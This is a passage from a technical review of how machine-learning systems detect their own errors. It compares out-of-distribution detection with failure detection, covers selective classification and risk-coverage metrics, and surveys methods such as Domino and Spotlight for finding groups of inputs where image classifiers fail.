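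A compromise is to compare the two periods' error rates at a mix that both periods share, for example 60% daylight and 40% dusk. Moving from the old mix to the shared one raises the error by 3 points, from 8% to 11%. Switching to the new error rates adds 4 points, bringing it to 15%, and moving to the new mix adds 5 more, bringing it to 20%. The middle step is possible only for kinds of picture that occur in both periods. If only the new batch includes night pictures, there is no old error rate for them, so their errors count towards the last step.

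The rise from 20% to 30% at dusk might not come from a change in the labels either. The new dusk pictures may be darker, and the two categories are too coarse to record that change in the inputs. In *Exploring Covariate and Concept Shift for Detection and Confidence Calibration*, Tian, Shen and colleagues (2021) note that with images the relation between input and label rarely changes without the inputs changing too. They therefore relax the formal definition of concept shift and require the distribution of inputs to stay only roughly the same.

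Tian and colleagues also try to tell changed appearance from changed meaning for single inputs. A class's logit is the length of the feature vector times the length of the class's weight vector times the cosine of the angle between them. They score changed appearance by the length of the feature vector, and changed meaning with a score based on the angles. In the simplified network without added constants, lowering the contrast shortens the feature vector without changing its direction, so it affects only the appearance score, as intended. Neither score would detect a dog whose features match a cat's.

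A drop in performance attributed to a change in inputs can still be due to a poor model. When the line is applied to inputs around 2, the relation $y = x^2$ hasn't changed, so the whole increase in error is attributed to the change in inputs. Replacing the line with a parabola removes that increase.

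## Is detecting unfamiliar data the same as detecting a model's errors?

A detector of unfamiliar inputs should treat $x = 2$ the same way for the line and the parabola, but a detector of errors should flag it only for the line.

Guérin and colleagues built a definition on this difference. Let $f(x)$ be a model's prediction and $\Omega(x)$ the correct answer. The *model scope* is the set of inputs on which the model is correct:

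$$D_f = \{x : f(x) = \Omega(x)\}$$

*Out-of-model-scope detection* means flagging every input outside $D_f$, which is the same task as failure detection. The subscript $f$ indicates that the scope depends on the network, so a different network, or the same one after retraining, has a different scope. Guérin and colleagues argue that researchers adopted OOD detection as a substitute for this task because they believed a network correctly handles whatever its training set contains.

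The two tasks have different ideal scores. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) gives the ideal OOD score as the density ratio from Bayes' rule, $p_{\text{OOD}}(x)/p_{\text{ID}}(x)$, which doesn't depend on the model. The ideal score for errors is the probability that the prediction is wrong, $1 - P(y = f(x) \mid x)$, which depends on the model and on label noise but not on the OOD density. The two scores rank inputs in the same order only if the model's error rate rises steadily with the density ratio.

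### Four cases in a thousand inputs

A model can be right or wrong about both familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Suppose a system receives 1,000 inputs, 900 of them familiar and 100 from a shifted source. The model gets 5% of the familiar inputs and 45% of the shifted inputs wrong.

| | Model correct | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 855 | 45 | 900 |
| Shifted | 55 | 45 | 100 |
| Total | 910 | 90 | 1,000 |

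A perfect OOD detector flags exactly the 100 shifted inputs. It catches 45 of the 90 errors and discards 55 correct answers. Its *error recall*, the share of errors it catches, is 50%, and its *error precision*, the share of its alarms that are errors, is 45%. The error rate among accepted predictions falls from 9% to 5%. A perfect error detector flags 90 inputs and accepts the other 910, for which every prediction is correct.

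If a better model got only 10% of the shifted inputs wrong but did no better on the familiar ones, the perfect OOD detector would flag the same 100 inputs, catching 10 of 55 errors and discarding 90 correct answers. If the shifted inputs were all aeroplanes sent to a cat-and-dog classifier, every answer on them would be wrong, so the detector would catch 100 of 145 errors and discard no correct answers. Whether a perfect detector is useful or mostly a nuisance therefore depends on the model and the kind of shift.

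### What a perfect OOD detector misses in practice

Guérin and colleagues ran this test on real data. They used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN as ID datasets and paired each with nine OOD sets. Three of the nine contained new classes, three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated test images, and three contained images with adversarial changes. They tested two networks, a DenseNet and a ResNet, on each of the 27 pairings, for 54 scenarios in total. Since they knew which dataset each image came from, they could simulate a perfect OOD detector and count the network's errors on the images it accepted.

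On inputs from new classes, the detector's error precision was always 1, because the classifier can't label such inputs correctly. But its median error recall over those 18 scenarios was below 0.93, so in at least half of them it missed more than 7% of the errors. On the other kinds of shift, recall was lower still, and the detector also rejected many correct predictions.

The median recall of 0.93 depends on the mix of inputs. The ResNet that Guérin and colleagues used for their brightness series misclassifies 6.3% of the ordinary CIFAR-10 test images. On 10,000 of those images and 10,000 images of new classes, a perfect OOD detector catches 10,000 of the model's 10,630 errors, a recall of 0.94. With only 100 images of new classes, it catches 100 of 730 errors, a recall of 0.14. When new classes are rare, most errors are on familiar inputs, so recall could be far below the published median.

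The researchers then compared six real monitors. Four used logits (MSP, energy, and each of these combined with ReAct), and two used features (the Mahalanobis score and *Outside-the-Box*). *Outside-the-Box* draws the smallest boxes that contain the training features and flags any input whose features fall outside them. For each pair of monitors, the researchers ran statistical tests across the 54 scenarios to see whether one was reliably better at finding OOD inputs, and whether one was reliably better at finding errors.

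The two sets of comparisons gave different results. Outside-the-Box clearly had the highest recall for errors but not for OOD inputs, and the benefit of adding ReAct was clearest when the goal was to find errors. An operator who chose a monitor by its OOD results could therefore pick the wrong one. The exact order of the monitors might change in use, because the score-based ones were given the threshold with the best balance of precision and recall, which an operator couldn't find without labelled failures.

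A monitor meant to detect errors should also be fitted differently from one meant to detect unfamiliar data. The ResNet misclassified 127 of its 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. These images are familiar data, but they are poor examples of inputs the network handles well. Leaving out such images when fitting a simple version of Outside-the-Box takes almost no extra work, and it raised average error recall over the 54 scenarios slightly, from 0.75 to 0.77, while precision stayed at about 0.68.

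### Selective classification and the risk-coverage curve

Recall and precision describe a detector at one threshold, and the right threshold depends on how many cases people can handle. In *selective classification*, the system answers when its score is high enough and abstains otherwise. The threshold sets a trade-off between *coverage*, the share of inputs the system answers, and *selective risk*, its error rate on those inputs. The perfect OOD detector in the 1,000-input example gives a coverage of 90% and a risk of 5%. An ordinary confidence score could have a lower risk at the same coverage. If the 100 least confident predictions included 60 of the 90 errors, the other 900 would contain 30, for a risk of 3.3%.

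*ShiftGuard* (2026) traces the theory to El-Yaniv and Wiener, and its application to deep networks to Geifman and El-Yaniv, whose algorithm picks a threshold with a guaranteed limit on the risk. The guarantee is calculated from the binomial distribution. Suppose the system answers 300 held-out inputs at a fixed threshold and gets all of them right. If its true risk were 1% or more, this would happen less than 5% of the time. The calculation assumes that later inputs come from the same distribution as the held-out ones, so the guarantee may not hold after a shift. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) calls covariate shift an underexplored problem for selective classification, even though many of the scores used for selective classification come from OOD detection.

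A *risk-coverage curve* plots the risk at every coverage. Accepting predictions one at a time, from most to least confident, gives the points on the curve. The table shows this for five predictions, of which the third and fifth are wrong.

| Predictions accepted | Latest one | Risk | Risk if both errors came last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | correct | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | correct | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | wrong | 0.33 | 0 |
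| 4 | correct | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 5 | wrong | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Average | | 0.197 | 0.130 |

The average risk, 0.197, is the *area under the risk-coverage curve*, or AURC, and lower is better. A perfect ranking of these predictions would still have an AURC of 0.130, because full coverage includes the two errors. AURC therefore depends on both the classifier's accuracy and the quality of the ranking. To isolate the ranking, *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) subtracts the AURC of a perfect ranking, which leaves an excess of 0.067 here.

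### A benchmark that counts errors

Jaeger and colleagues chose AURC because some methods change the classifier as well as the score. ConfidNet, for example, trains an extra network to predict the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class. It separated right from wrong predictions with a higher AUROC than a baseline that uses *dropout*, averaging the softmax probabilities over 50 runs with random parts of the network switched off in each. But training with dropout also made the classifier more accurate, which AUROC doesn't measure. By AURC, which also depends on the classifier's accuracy, the dropout baseline was better on the ordinary test images of both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

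The researchers also objected that earlier tests were too narrow. Papers on misclassification mostly used unshifted test data, and papers on OOD detection used only new classes. Their benchmark, FD-Shifts, covers six datasets, including microscope images of tissue and photographs from wildlife cameras. It tests classifiers on ordinary images, 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths, new classes, and new sub-classes of known classes. For example, a classifier with the label "ape" might be tested on a kind of ape missing from its training pictures. For the new-class tests, the researchers removed familiar images that the classifier got wrong, so that accepting them would not affect a score's result.

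The table shows part of the results, for a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on CIFAR-100. Each figure is an AURC, the average error rate among accepted images, in percent.

| Test images | MSP | Largest logit | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.4 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| New sub-classes | 7.0 | 8.6 | 15.8 |
| Corrupted | 6.9 | 7.9 | 8.3 |
| New classes (CIFAR-10) | 23.8 | 22.6 | 21.9 |

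Either MSP or its dropout version was best or close to best on every part of the benchmark except new classes. No method from the literature beat the MSP baseline across all the tests. Even on new classes, the OOD scores weren't always better. For animals held out of the wildlife photographs, the same type of network had a better AURC with MSP (26.7%) than with the Mahalanobis score (36.0%).

Earlier comparisons may have underrated MSP because of rounding. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, a class whose logit leads the others by more than about 17 gets a probability of exactly 1, so images with leads of 20 and 30 get the same score. With the vision transformer on CIFAR-10, this happened to 82% of the test images. Switching to 64-bit arithmetic raised MSP's AUROC for detecting errors from 0.859 to 0.949. Jaeger and colleagues used 64-bit arithmetic throughout.

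The benchmark also tested whether separating aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty helps. In theory, the average entropy of the dropout runs should find errors on ordinary images, and their mutual information should do better on shifted ones. The average entropy was generally better on ordinary images, but mutual information was not generally better on shifted ones.

### Defining "out of distribution" by the model

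*Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Averly and Chao, 2023) keeps the term OOD but proposes a *model-specific* definition. A detector should accept an input if the deployed classifier labels it correctly, whichever dataset it came from, and reject it otherwise. It should therefore always reject inputs from new classes, because the classifier has no correct label for them.

Older conventions then become special cases. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) introduced the full-spectrum rule, which accepts every altered picture of a known class. This rule would be right for a classifier that never errs on those classes. The opposite convention, rejecting every altered picture, would suit a classifier that is always right on familiar images and always wrong on altered ones.

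Averly and Chao show why neither extreme fits real networks. They set MSP's threshold to accept 95% of ordinary ImageNet pictures, then applied it to four collections with the same classes but different images. ImageNetV2 is an imitation of the original collection made a decade later, and ImageNet-A contains natural photographs selected because a classifier got them wrong. All figures are percentages.

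| Images | ResNet-50: correct | ResNet-50: accepted | CLIP: correct | CLIP: accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 72.4 | 93.9 | 59.5 | 95.4 |
| Sketches | 24.1 | 65.7 | 35.5 | 78.4 |
| Renditions | 36.2 | 71.6 | 60.6 | 92.3 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.0 | 81.5 | 22.8 | 89.5 |

If the goal is to reject all renditions, MSP does worse with CLIP than with ResNet-50, accepting 92.3% of them instead of 72%. But CLIP also labels many more renditions correctly, so much of that acceptance is appropriate. Even so, CLIP labels only 60.6% correctly, so at least 32% of all renditions are both accepted and mislabeled, compared with at least 35% for ResNet-50.

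The researchers compared five detectors on networks that differed in depth, architecture, training and pretraining. With every network, MSP accepted the fewest misclassified familiar images. It was also generally the best at separating right from wrong predictions on altered images, but no detector was clearly best on new classes. More accurate networks usually made errors easier to detect. One exception was a ResNet-50 trained with a newer recipe that included label smoothing and longer training. It was more accurate than many other networks, but its errors were harder to detect.

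Their definition also suggests a stricter threshold. The usual rule accepts 95% of familiar inputs, including those the classifier gets wrong. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 held-out predictions are wrong, and that the 50 lowest scores belong to 30 of these errors and 20 correct predictions. The usual rule rejects those 50. A rule that accepts 95% of the *correct* predictions can reject 47 of them, so the threshold can rise until it excludes 27 more correct predictions. With this change, all five detectors accepted a smaller share of images from new classes, and MSP improved the most.

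Baek and colleagues say that the model-specific definition exposes problems in existing methods but doesn't solve them. Averly and Chao chose not to propose a new detector, though they suspect that combining MSP with other scores would help.

### How a better new-class detector can be worse at finding errors

Yang and colleagues compared detectors on ImageNet-OOD, the test set they built to isolate new classes. The largest logit was slightly better than MSP at separating new classes from ordinary ImageNet pictures (AUROC 0.805 against 0.798) but worse at separating correct predictions from failures (0.841 against 0.869). This reversal is puzzling because both tests require a detector to flag the new classes.

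When the classifier gets a familiar image wrong, a new-class test still counts the image as in-distribution and rewards a detector for accepting it, while a failure test requires the detector to flag it. An example with three invented images shows how this difference can reverse the result.

| Picture | Logits | MSP | Largest logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, labelled correctly | 8, 2, 1 | 0.997 | 8 |
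| Familiar, wrong label narrowly ahead | 10, 9.5, 3 | 0.62 | 10 |
| New class | 4, 1, 0 | 0.94 | 4 |

The largest logit ranks the new-class picture as the least familiar, which is a perfect result in a new-class test, but it ranks the misclassified picture above the correct one. MSP ranks the correct picture above both failures, which is a perfect result for finding failures. But it ranks the misclassified picture below the new-class one, which counts as an error in a new-class test.

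Yang and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared the rankings of real images. The two scores ranked the new-class images almost identically. MSP ranked correctly classified ImageNet images slightly higher than the largest logit did, but the largest logit was slightly better at detecting new classes because it ranked more of the misclassified ImageNet images as familiar.

MSP was also the best of nine detectors in all five of their failure tests, including those with corrupted images, renditions and sketches. ReAct did badly, with an AUROC of 0.657 for failures on ImageNet-OOD, compared with 0.831 for the plain energy score. Guérin and colleagues had found that ReAct helped, but they used smaller images, other networks and a different measure. Advice about a particular detector may therefore not carry over to other setups, even when the goal is the same.

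### Reasons to keep a separate alarm for unfamiliar data

Some operators do want to find new classes. Yang and colleagues mention systems that learn new categories over time and need examples of them. In the CIFAR-10 calculation with 100 images of new classes, a perfect error detector would raise 730 alarms, and only about one in seven would be for an image of a new class. Someone collecting pictures for a new label would have to sort out the rest by hand.

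*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) proposes separate detectors for new categories and changed conditions. One would flag a bicycle as an unknown concept, and the other would flag that the system is running at night, when its accuracy will probably drop. The detector for changed conditions might be fairly simple, since *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* reports near-perfect detection of altered appearance with a probabilistic model of low-level image statistics.

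Counting errors can also give a model too much credit for lucky guesses. Suppose a cat-and-dog classifier receives 100 photographs so dark that nothing is visible, half of them of dogs, and labels every one "dog". Fifty of the photographs are within its model scope, but no detector can tell them from the other fifty. If a detector rejected all 100, a test based on errors would count 50 correct answers as wrongly rejected. The ideal error score avoids this problem by giving every dark photograph a 0.5 probability of error. A similar concern applies to the 55 correct answers on shifted inputs in the 1,000-input example. Until someone labels a sample of the shifted inputs, the operator doesn't know whether the model's error rate on them is 5% or 45%, and may reasonably refuse such inputs in a high-risk use.

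A more practical difficulty is that operators don't have labels at run time. Guérin and colleagues argue that researchers should measure error detection directly because it is easy to do, which is true with a labelled benchmark. In use, measuring the error rate requires someone to supply correct answers, which may arrive months later or never. Operators may not know the source of a single input either, but they often know when a new camera or hospital has started to send data, and they can compare batches of inputs without labelling them.

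These are good reasons to flag unfamiliar data, but they don't justify treating a high OOD score on a benchmark as evidence that a system will detect its own errors. Guérin, Jaeger and their colleagues object mainly to that practice.

### Is maximum softmax probability still hard to beat?

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, used rank-based tests to group scores whose differences were not statistically significant. Simple scores based on class probabilities dominated the detection of errors on known classes, on both convolutional networks and vision transformers. The ranking changed for OOD inputs. On convolutional networks, scores based on the margin between classes did best when the shift was small, and scores based on feature geometry became more competitive as the shift grew.

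*Interpretable Failure Detection with Human-Level Concepts* (2025) and *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) repeat the finding but add little independent evidence, because they cite earlier evaluations. The 2026 paper also cites a benchmark of medical images under distribution shift in which no single score was consistently best.

Shin and Kim pose the most direct challenge. They tested MSP, 18 other existing scores and a new one, CANARY. The table gives AUROCs for separating correct from wrong predictions, averaged over 75 image-corruption settings plus ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R.

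| Score | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.854 | 0.853 | 0.832 |
| Energy | 0.774 | 0.760 | 0.675 |
| ViM | 0.707 | 0.776 | 0.754 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.423 | 0.807 | 0.776 |
| CANARY | 0.855 | 0.858 | 0.841 |

Scores designed for OOD detection did much worse than MSP, and on one network the Mahalanobis score was worse than guessing. Shin and Kim attribute this to feature distances mostly measuring how clearly a picture belongs to one class rather than another, which MSP already captures. CANARY therefore discards the 512 directions in which the features of correctly classified training pictures vary most. It then uses the remaining directions to measure the distance from a new picture to its 100th nearest neighbour among correctly classified training pictures of the predicted class.

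To combine this distance with MSP, CANARY converts each to a value between 0 and 1 that shows how typical it is of correct predictions. Calling these values $s_r$ for the distance and $s_m$ for MSP, the combined score is

$$S = w \ln s_m + (1-w) \ln s_r$$

with a weight $w$ between 0.70 and 0.95 on the main networks, chosen using labelled ID images. Suppose $w = 0.9$. A picture with $s_m = 0.5$ and $s_r = 0.02$ scores −1.02, while one with $s_m = 0.4$ and $s_r = 0.4$ scores −0.92. The picture with the higher softmax confidence now ranks lower, because its features are very unusual for the class the network chose.

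CANARY matched or beat MSP in 382 of 385 combinations of network and shift, measured by excess AURC. The gains were small, at less than 0.01 of AUROC on each network in the table, and were largest where MSP was weakest. Shin and Kim tested their own method, so an independent comparison would be useful. None of these tests included new classes. An existing OOD detector, fDBD, which uses the distance to the classifier's decision boundaries, also beat MSP on CIFAR-100 and its corrupted versions. With a ResNet-18, its AUROC was 0.801, compared with 0.792 for MSP and 0.796 for CANARY.

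Both parts of CANARY can still miss a confident error if the picture's features are typical of the wrong class. Shin and Kim acknowledge this limit and suggest that detecting such errors will require information from outside the features, such as the raw image.

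## How are the regions where a model fails found?

If a model makes the same confident mistake on many similar pictures, someone who has the correct labels can find the pattern by examining the pictures together. They are looking for a *failure slice*, a describable group of inputs on which the model's error rate is unusually high. They usually search before deployment or between updates, and the result is a description, such as "dogs photographed at night", rather than an alarm about one input.

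A good overall accuracy can hide such a group. Suppose a developer tests a cat-and-dog classifier on 1,000 pictures.

| Pictures | Number | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taken at night | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| All others | 950 | 920 | 97% |
| Total | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |

Night pictures make up 5% of the test set but account for 20 of the model's 50 errors. If they also made up 5% of the training set, they are in-distribution, and an OOD detector should not flag them.

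Finding a group of inputs on which a model performs poorly requires correct answers or a substitute for them, while OOD detection requires neither. The substitute might be a person who labels pictures on request, or a second model that predicts the first one's errors. Group labels are optional. If the dataset recorded the time of day, for example, the developer could compute the accuracy at night directly. *Slice discovery* is the search for weak groups that the dataset doesn't label.

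### Domino: group the pictures, then name the groups

In *Domino*, Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) propose a three-step method. The first step turns each picture into an *embedding*, a vector of numbers, using a network such as CLIP that places pictures and text in the same space.

The next step fits a *mixture model*, which treats the data as a blend of hidden groups. Each group has a size, a Gaussian cloud of embeddings, a distribution over correct labels and a distribution over the classifier's predictions. Write $z_i$ for the embedding of picture $i$, $y_i$ for its correct label, $\hat y_i$ for the prediction and $S_j$ for membership of group $j$. The algorithm adjusts the groups to maximise

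$$\sum_i \log \sum_j P(S_j)\,P(z_i \mid S_j)\,P(y_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma}\,P(\hat y_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma}$$

The exponent $\gamma$ controls how much the labels and predictions count relative to the embedding. Suppose the classifier predicts "cat" for a picture of a dog, and the picture's embedding fits a group of well-classified dogs 100 times better than it fits an equally large group of misclassified dogs. The prediction "cat" has a probability of 0.05 in the well-classified group and 0.6 in the misclassified one, which is 12 times higher. With $\gamma = 1$, the well-classified group is still the better fit, by about 8 to 1. With $\gamma = 2$, the factor of 12 is squared, and the misclassified group fits better, by about 1.4 to 1. A large $\gamma$ therefore groups errors together, but the pictures in a group may have little else in common.

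To name a group, Domino averages the group's embeddings and subtracts the average embedding of its most common class. It then compares the result with the embeddings of thousands of phrases and returns the closest match. For the night-time dogs, the subtraction should remove most of the "dog" meaning and leave "at night".

The results depend heavily on the embedding. On photographs, CLIP and another general-purpose image network each scored nearly 15 points higher than the classifier's own features. The score was the share of the top ten pictures in a found group that belonged to the true slice. This fits the earlier experiment in which a classifier's features mixed up dogs with cats. The gap was much smaller when the classifier had learned to rely on a misleading cue, because its features then represented that cue.

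### Spotlight: search for the worst region directly

d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021), in *The Spotlight*, skip the division into groups. Their algorithm searches the space of the model's own features for one compact region where the average loss is high. An input with features $x_i$ gets the weight

$$k_i = \max\left(1 - \tau \lVert x_i - \mu \rVert^2,\; 0\right)$$

where $\mu$ is the centre of the region and a larger $\tau$ makes it narrower. The algorithm chooses $\mu$ and $\tau$ to maximise the weighted average loss, on condition that the weights add up to at least a chosen size $S$. Without that condition, the region could shrink onto the single worst example. The researchers set $S$ to 2% of the dataset for images and 5% for other data. To find further regions, the algorithm reduces the losses inside the region it has just found and searches again.

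For a model that labels Amazon reviews as positive or negative, the top region contained reviews in Spanish, which the model consistently called negative because it had trained only on English. Reading the reviews with the highest individual losses would not have revealed this, since nearly all of them were mislabelled. One called a CD a waste of money but had a rating of four or five stars. On photographs of faces, the regions included side views, young children, and black faces in poor lighting. Results on chest X-rays and on a question-answering dataset were more ambiguous.

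Spotlight can group errors from several classes, such as the tools that an ImageNet classifier confuses with one another. However, a person has to work out what the inputs in a region have in common, and Spotlight requires access to the model's features. Domino supplies a name for each region and needs only the model's outputs, so an outsider can use it on a model that a company offers as an online service.

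### How often do they find a real slice?

Nobody has a complete list of a real model's weaknesses, so researchers test these methods on slices they have planted. Eyuboglu and colleagues created 1,235 test settings from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Some settings had a subclass that was rare in training, some had a misleading cue that went along with the correct label, and some had a subclass with many wrong labels. They report that Domino identified 36% of the planted slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. On photographs, the phrase Domino ranked first was the slice's name or a synonym in 35% of the rare slices, 41% of those with a misleading cue and 39% of those with wrong labels. But on slices with a misleading cue, a crude baseline that sorts pictures by their correct label and prediction did better than Domino's mixture model.

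Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, wanted to count false discoveries as well as misses. They generated simple pictures of shapes and trained networks to detect squares, deliberately mislabeling the training pictures that had certain combinations of features. They knew every slice on which each network failed, so they could also tell when a reported slice was spurious. They then planted slices in COCO, a collection of everyday photographs.

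| Method | Planted slices found, synthetic pictures | Reported groups that were false, synthetic pictures | Planted slices found, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 43% | 3% | 9% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 9% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 7% | 38% |
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 2% | 48% |

Barlow uses a decision tree to pick out groups with many errors. PlaneSpot, the researchers' own method, compresses the classifier's features to two dimensions, then clusters images using those features and the classifier's confidence. All four methods found far fewer slices in photographs, even though the rule for counting a slice as found was looser there. They also did worse when a model had several planted slices, often because they merged two into one.

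The false-discovery figures are probably too optimistic. The synthetic networks were about 99% accurate outside the planted slices, so few stray errors could form a spurious group. The researchers couldn't calculate a false-discovery rate for photographs, because those networks may have real weaknesses that nobody planted.

Finding a group of inputs where a model fails is useful only if someone draws the right conclusion from it. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) showed 15 computer science students groups of COCO pictures and asked them to describe where the model did badly. The researchers then collected pictures that matched each description, and counted the description as correct if the model's accuracy on them was at least 20 points below its accuracy for that kind of object in general.

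Of the 136 descriptions that could be checked, 51% were correct. The figure was 73% for groups from Domino, 49% for groups from PlaneSpot and 35% for random collections of errors. Only the difference between Domino and the random collections was statistically significant. PlaneSpot had found more planted slices than Domino, so a method's success at finding planted slices may be a poor guide to how well it helps people understand natural errors.

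Students' descriptions were no more likely to be correct when they fit most of the pictures in a group. When at least 15 of the 20 pictures matched the description, it was correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all groups from the two algorithms. Three students saw each group, and they gave equivalent descriptions for only a quarter of the groups, including one they all described as "broccoli on pizza".

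### Bad groups that appear by chance

Plumb and colleagues give an example of how a group of similar errors can mislead. Suppose a model is 90% accurate on pictures of zebras with people. A method that looks for errors might return only the 10% that the model gets wrong. Seeing only these errors, an investigator could conclude that the model always fails on such pictures.

Searching many groups also finds some with low accuracy by chance. Suppose a classifier is 95% accurate on every kind of picture, and an investigator divides the test set into 1,000 random groups of 20. About 16 groups will contain four or more errors, an accuracy of 80% or less. If the investigator reports only the worst groups, the classifier will appear to have weaknesses that don't exist.

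One remedy is to require stronger evidence when more groups are tested. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the acceptable risk of a false alarm by the number of groups tested. To keep the total risk below 5% across 1,000 groups, the investigator should report a group only if it has at least seven errors in 20. That rule would miss about a quarter of groups whose true accuracy is 60%. The correction is also hard to apply to Domino or Spotlight, because they choose from a practically unlimited number of possible groups.

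Testing each suspicious group on fresh data works better. If the investigator collects 20 new pictures for a group that looked bad only by chance, the probability of four or more errors is 1.6%. For a group on which the model's true accuracy is 60%, the probability is 98%.

The new pictures must be chosen without using the model's errors. Sorting them with Domino's fitted mixture would repeat the original problem, because the mixture uses each picture's label and prediction to assign it to a group. The investigator should write down the description, collect new pictures that match it, and only then look at the predictions. Johnson and colleagues used CLIP to rank pictures by similarity to each description and checked the matches by hand.

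### Unknown unknowns

These methods need a labelled dataset that contains the failures, and a random sample may contain almost none. Hate speech appears on fewer than one web page in a thousand. If a classifier recognises 95% of such pages, a reviewer would have to read about 20,000 random pages to find one that it missed. Reviewing the pages the classifier is least certain about finds more errors, but misses those it makes with high confidence.

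Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, in *Beat the Machine*, call these confident errors *unknown unknowns* and paid people to find them. Workers submitted web addresses that they thought would fool a classifier. They earned up to 50 cents for each error that other people confirmed, with higher payments for errors the classifier had made confidently. In an early version, workers mostly submitted harmless pages that the classifier had flagged, because those were easier to find. The researchers therefore made the search for missed hate speech a separate task.

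For hate speech, 27% of the pages that workers submitted were errors, compared with 9% when reviewers checked a sample spread evenly over the classifier's confidence scores. For adult content, more than 25% of the submitted pages were errors, compared with 16% of the sample. These percentages don't estimate how often the classifier fails in use, since the workers were looking for failures. In a quarter of the errors that workers found, the classifier had been 100% confident that the page was harmless. Attenberg and colleagues also found that the errors formed coherent groups rather than being isolated cases.

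*Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) automated the choice of which inputs to label. In its example, every dog in the training set is black and the cats are white or brown. A classifier can separate them by colour alone, so it mistakes a white dog for a cat with high confidence. The method gathers the inputs that the model confidently assigned to one class, divides them into groups with similar features and confidence, and chooses inputs one at a time for a person to label.

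To decide where to look next, it treats the groups like slot machines with unknown payouts. In a simplified version, each group's priority is the share of errors found there so far plus a bonus for having been tried less often:

$$\text{priority} = \frac{\text{errors found}}{n} + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln t}{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of inputs labelled in the group and $t$ the number labelled overall. After 100 labels, a group with 20 errors in 40 tries has a priority of 0.98, while one with a single error in five tries has 1.56, so the next label goes to the less explored group. The full method also subtracts the cost of each label and allows for groups running out of inputs.

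On a set of 25,000 cat and dog pictures, the search used many labels on brown dogs, which were missing from the training set, and few on white cats, which were common in it. It found errors more efficiently than labelling the least confident predictions or the pictures farthest from the training data. The comparison somewhat favours the search, because it adjusted after each label while the other two methods followed a fixed order. The picture features were also crude by current standards, so distance might work better now, but in this test it was not a good enough guide to the model's errors.

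The search can work only if errors cluster and the available features distinguish the clusters. It is also rewarded for collecting near-identical errors. *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence* (2018) reports that Bansal and Weld raised this objection and proposed rewarding coverage of different areas instead. *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* combines algorithms and people by learning simple rules that describe the model's confident predictions and challenging workers with them.

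The share of errors a model makes with high confidence depends on the kind of model. *Do Not Trust a Model Because It is Confident* (2022) compared two models that predict whether students will pass a course. Their accuracy was similar, but the random forest made more of its errors with low confidence, while the recurrent neural network made more with high confidence. An instructor who reviewed only the low-confidence predictions would therefore catch a smaller share of the neural network's errors than of the random forest's.

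### Can one model learn where another fails?

A second model that predicts a classifier's errors could rank unlabelled inputs so that people label the most likely errors first. Han and Zhang (2025), in *Unveiling AI's Blind Spots*, call the predictor the *mentor* and the classifier the *mentee*. The mentor receives the same picture as the mentee and has two outputs. One imitates the mentee's class probabilities, and the other predicts whether the mentee is right. In one test on CIFAR-10, removing the imitation reduced the mentor's accuracy from 64.9% to 59.3%.

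The researchers trained mentors on ordinary, corrupted or adversarial pictures and tested every mentor on all three kinds. Because most of the mentee's predictions are correct, a mentor that always answered "right" would have a high plain accuracy. The researchers therefore averaged each mentor's accuracy on the mentee's correct predictions with its accuracy on the errors, so that guessing gives 50%.

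Mentors trained on adversarial pictures did best overall, so what they had learned carried over to errors on ordinary and corrupted pictures. But the adversarial changes had to be small. A vision transformer mentor tested on CIFAR-10 pictures was 74.3% accurate when trained with the smallest changes and 49.7% accurate with the largest. Han and Zhang attribute this to the fact that slightly altered pictures lie close to the mentee's decision boundary, which helps the mentor learn where it is.

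Their best mentor reached 70.4% on ImageNet, against 66.7% for the best earlier method and 65.1% for MSP with a fixed threshold. Comparing it with MSP by AUROC would be more informative. An accuracy of 70% is also modest when errors are rare. If the mentor were 70% accurate on both right and wrong predictions, then in the test of 1,000 cats and dogs it would catch 35 of the 50 errors and wrongly flag 285 correct predictions.

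Mentors also transferred between models. A mentor trained on the errors of a ResNet-50 usually predicted those of a vision transformer about as well, and vice versa. Han and Zhang conclude that the two networks make similar errors. Transfer helps an operator who can't retrain the mentor for every update, but it suggests that mentors partly learn which pictures are hard for any network, rather than the faults of a particular one. The corrupted pictures were altered versions of familiar datasets, so the transfer results don't show whether a mentor would find errors on data from a new camera.

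### Finding the weak areas of language models

The same search is harder for a language model, which may answer questions on any subject. *EvalTree* (2025) uses a language model to describe the ability that each question in a benchmark tests. It turns the descriptions into embeddings, clusters them repeatedly into a tree, and uses a language model to summarise each branch. A broad branch such as "mathematics" might contain a narrower one for probability problems. The tested model's accuracy on each branch then shows where it is weak. Building the branches without looking at errors avoids the zebra problem, but a large tree still has many branches that could look bad by chance.

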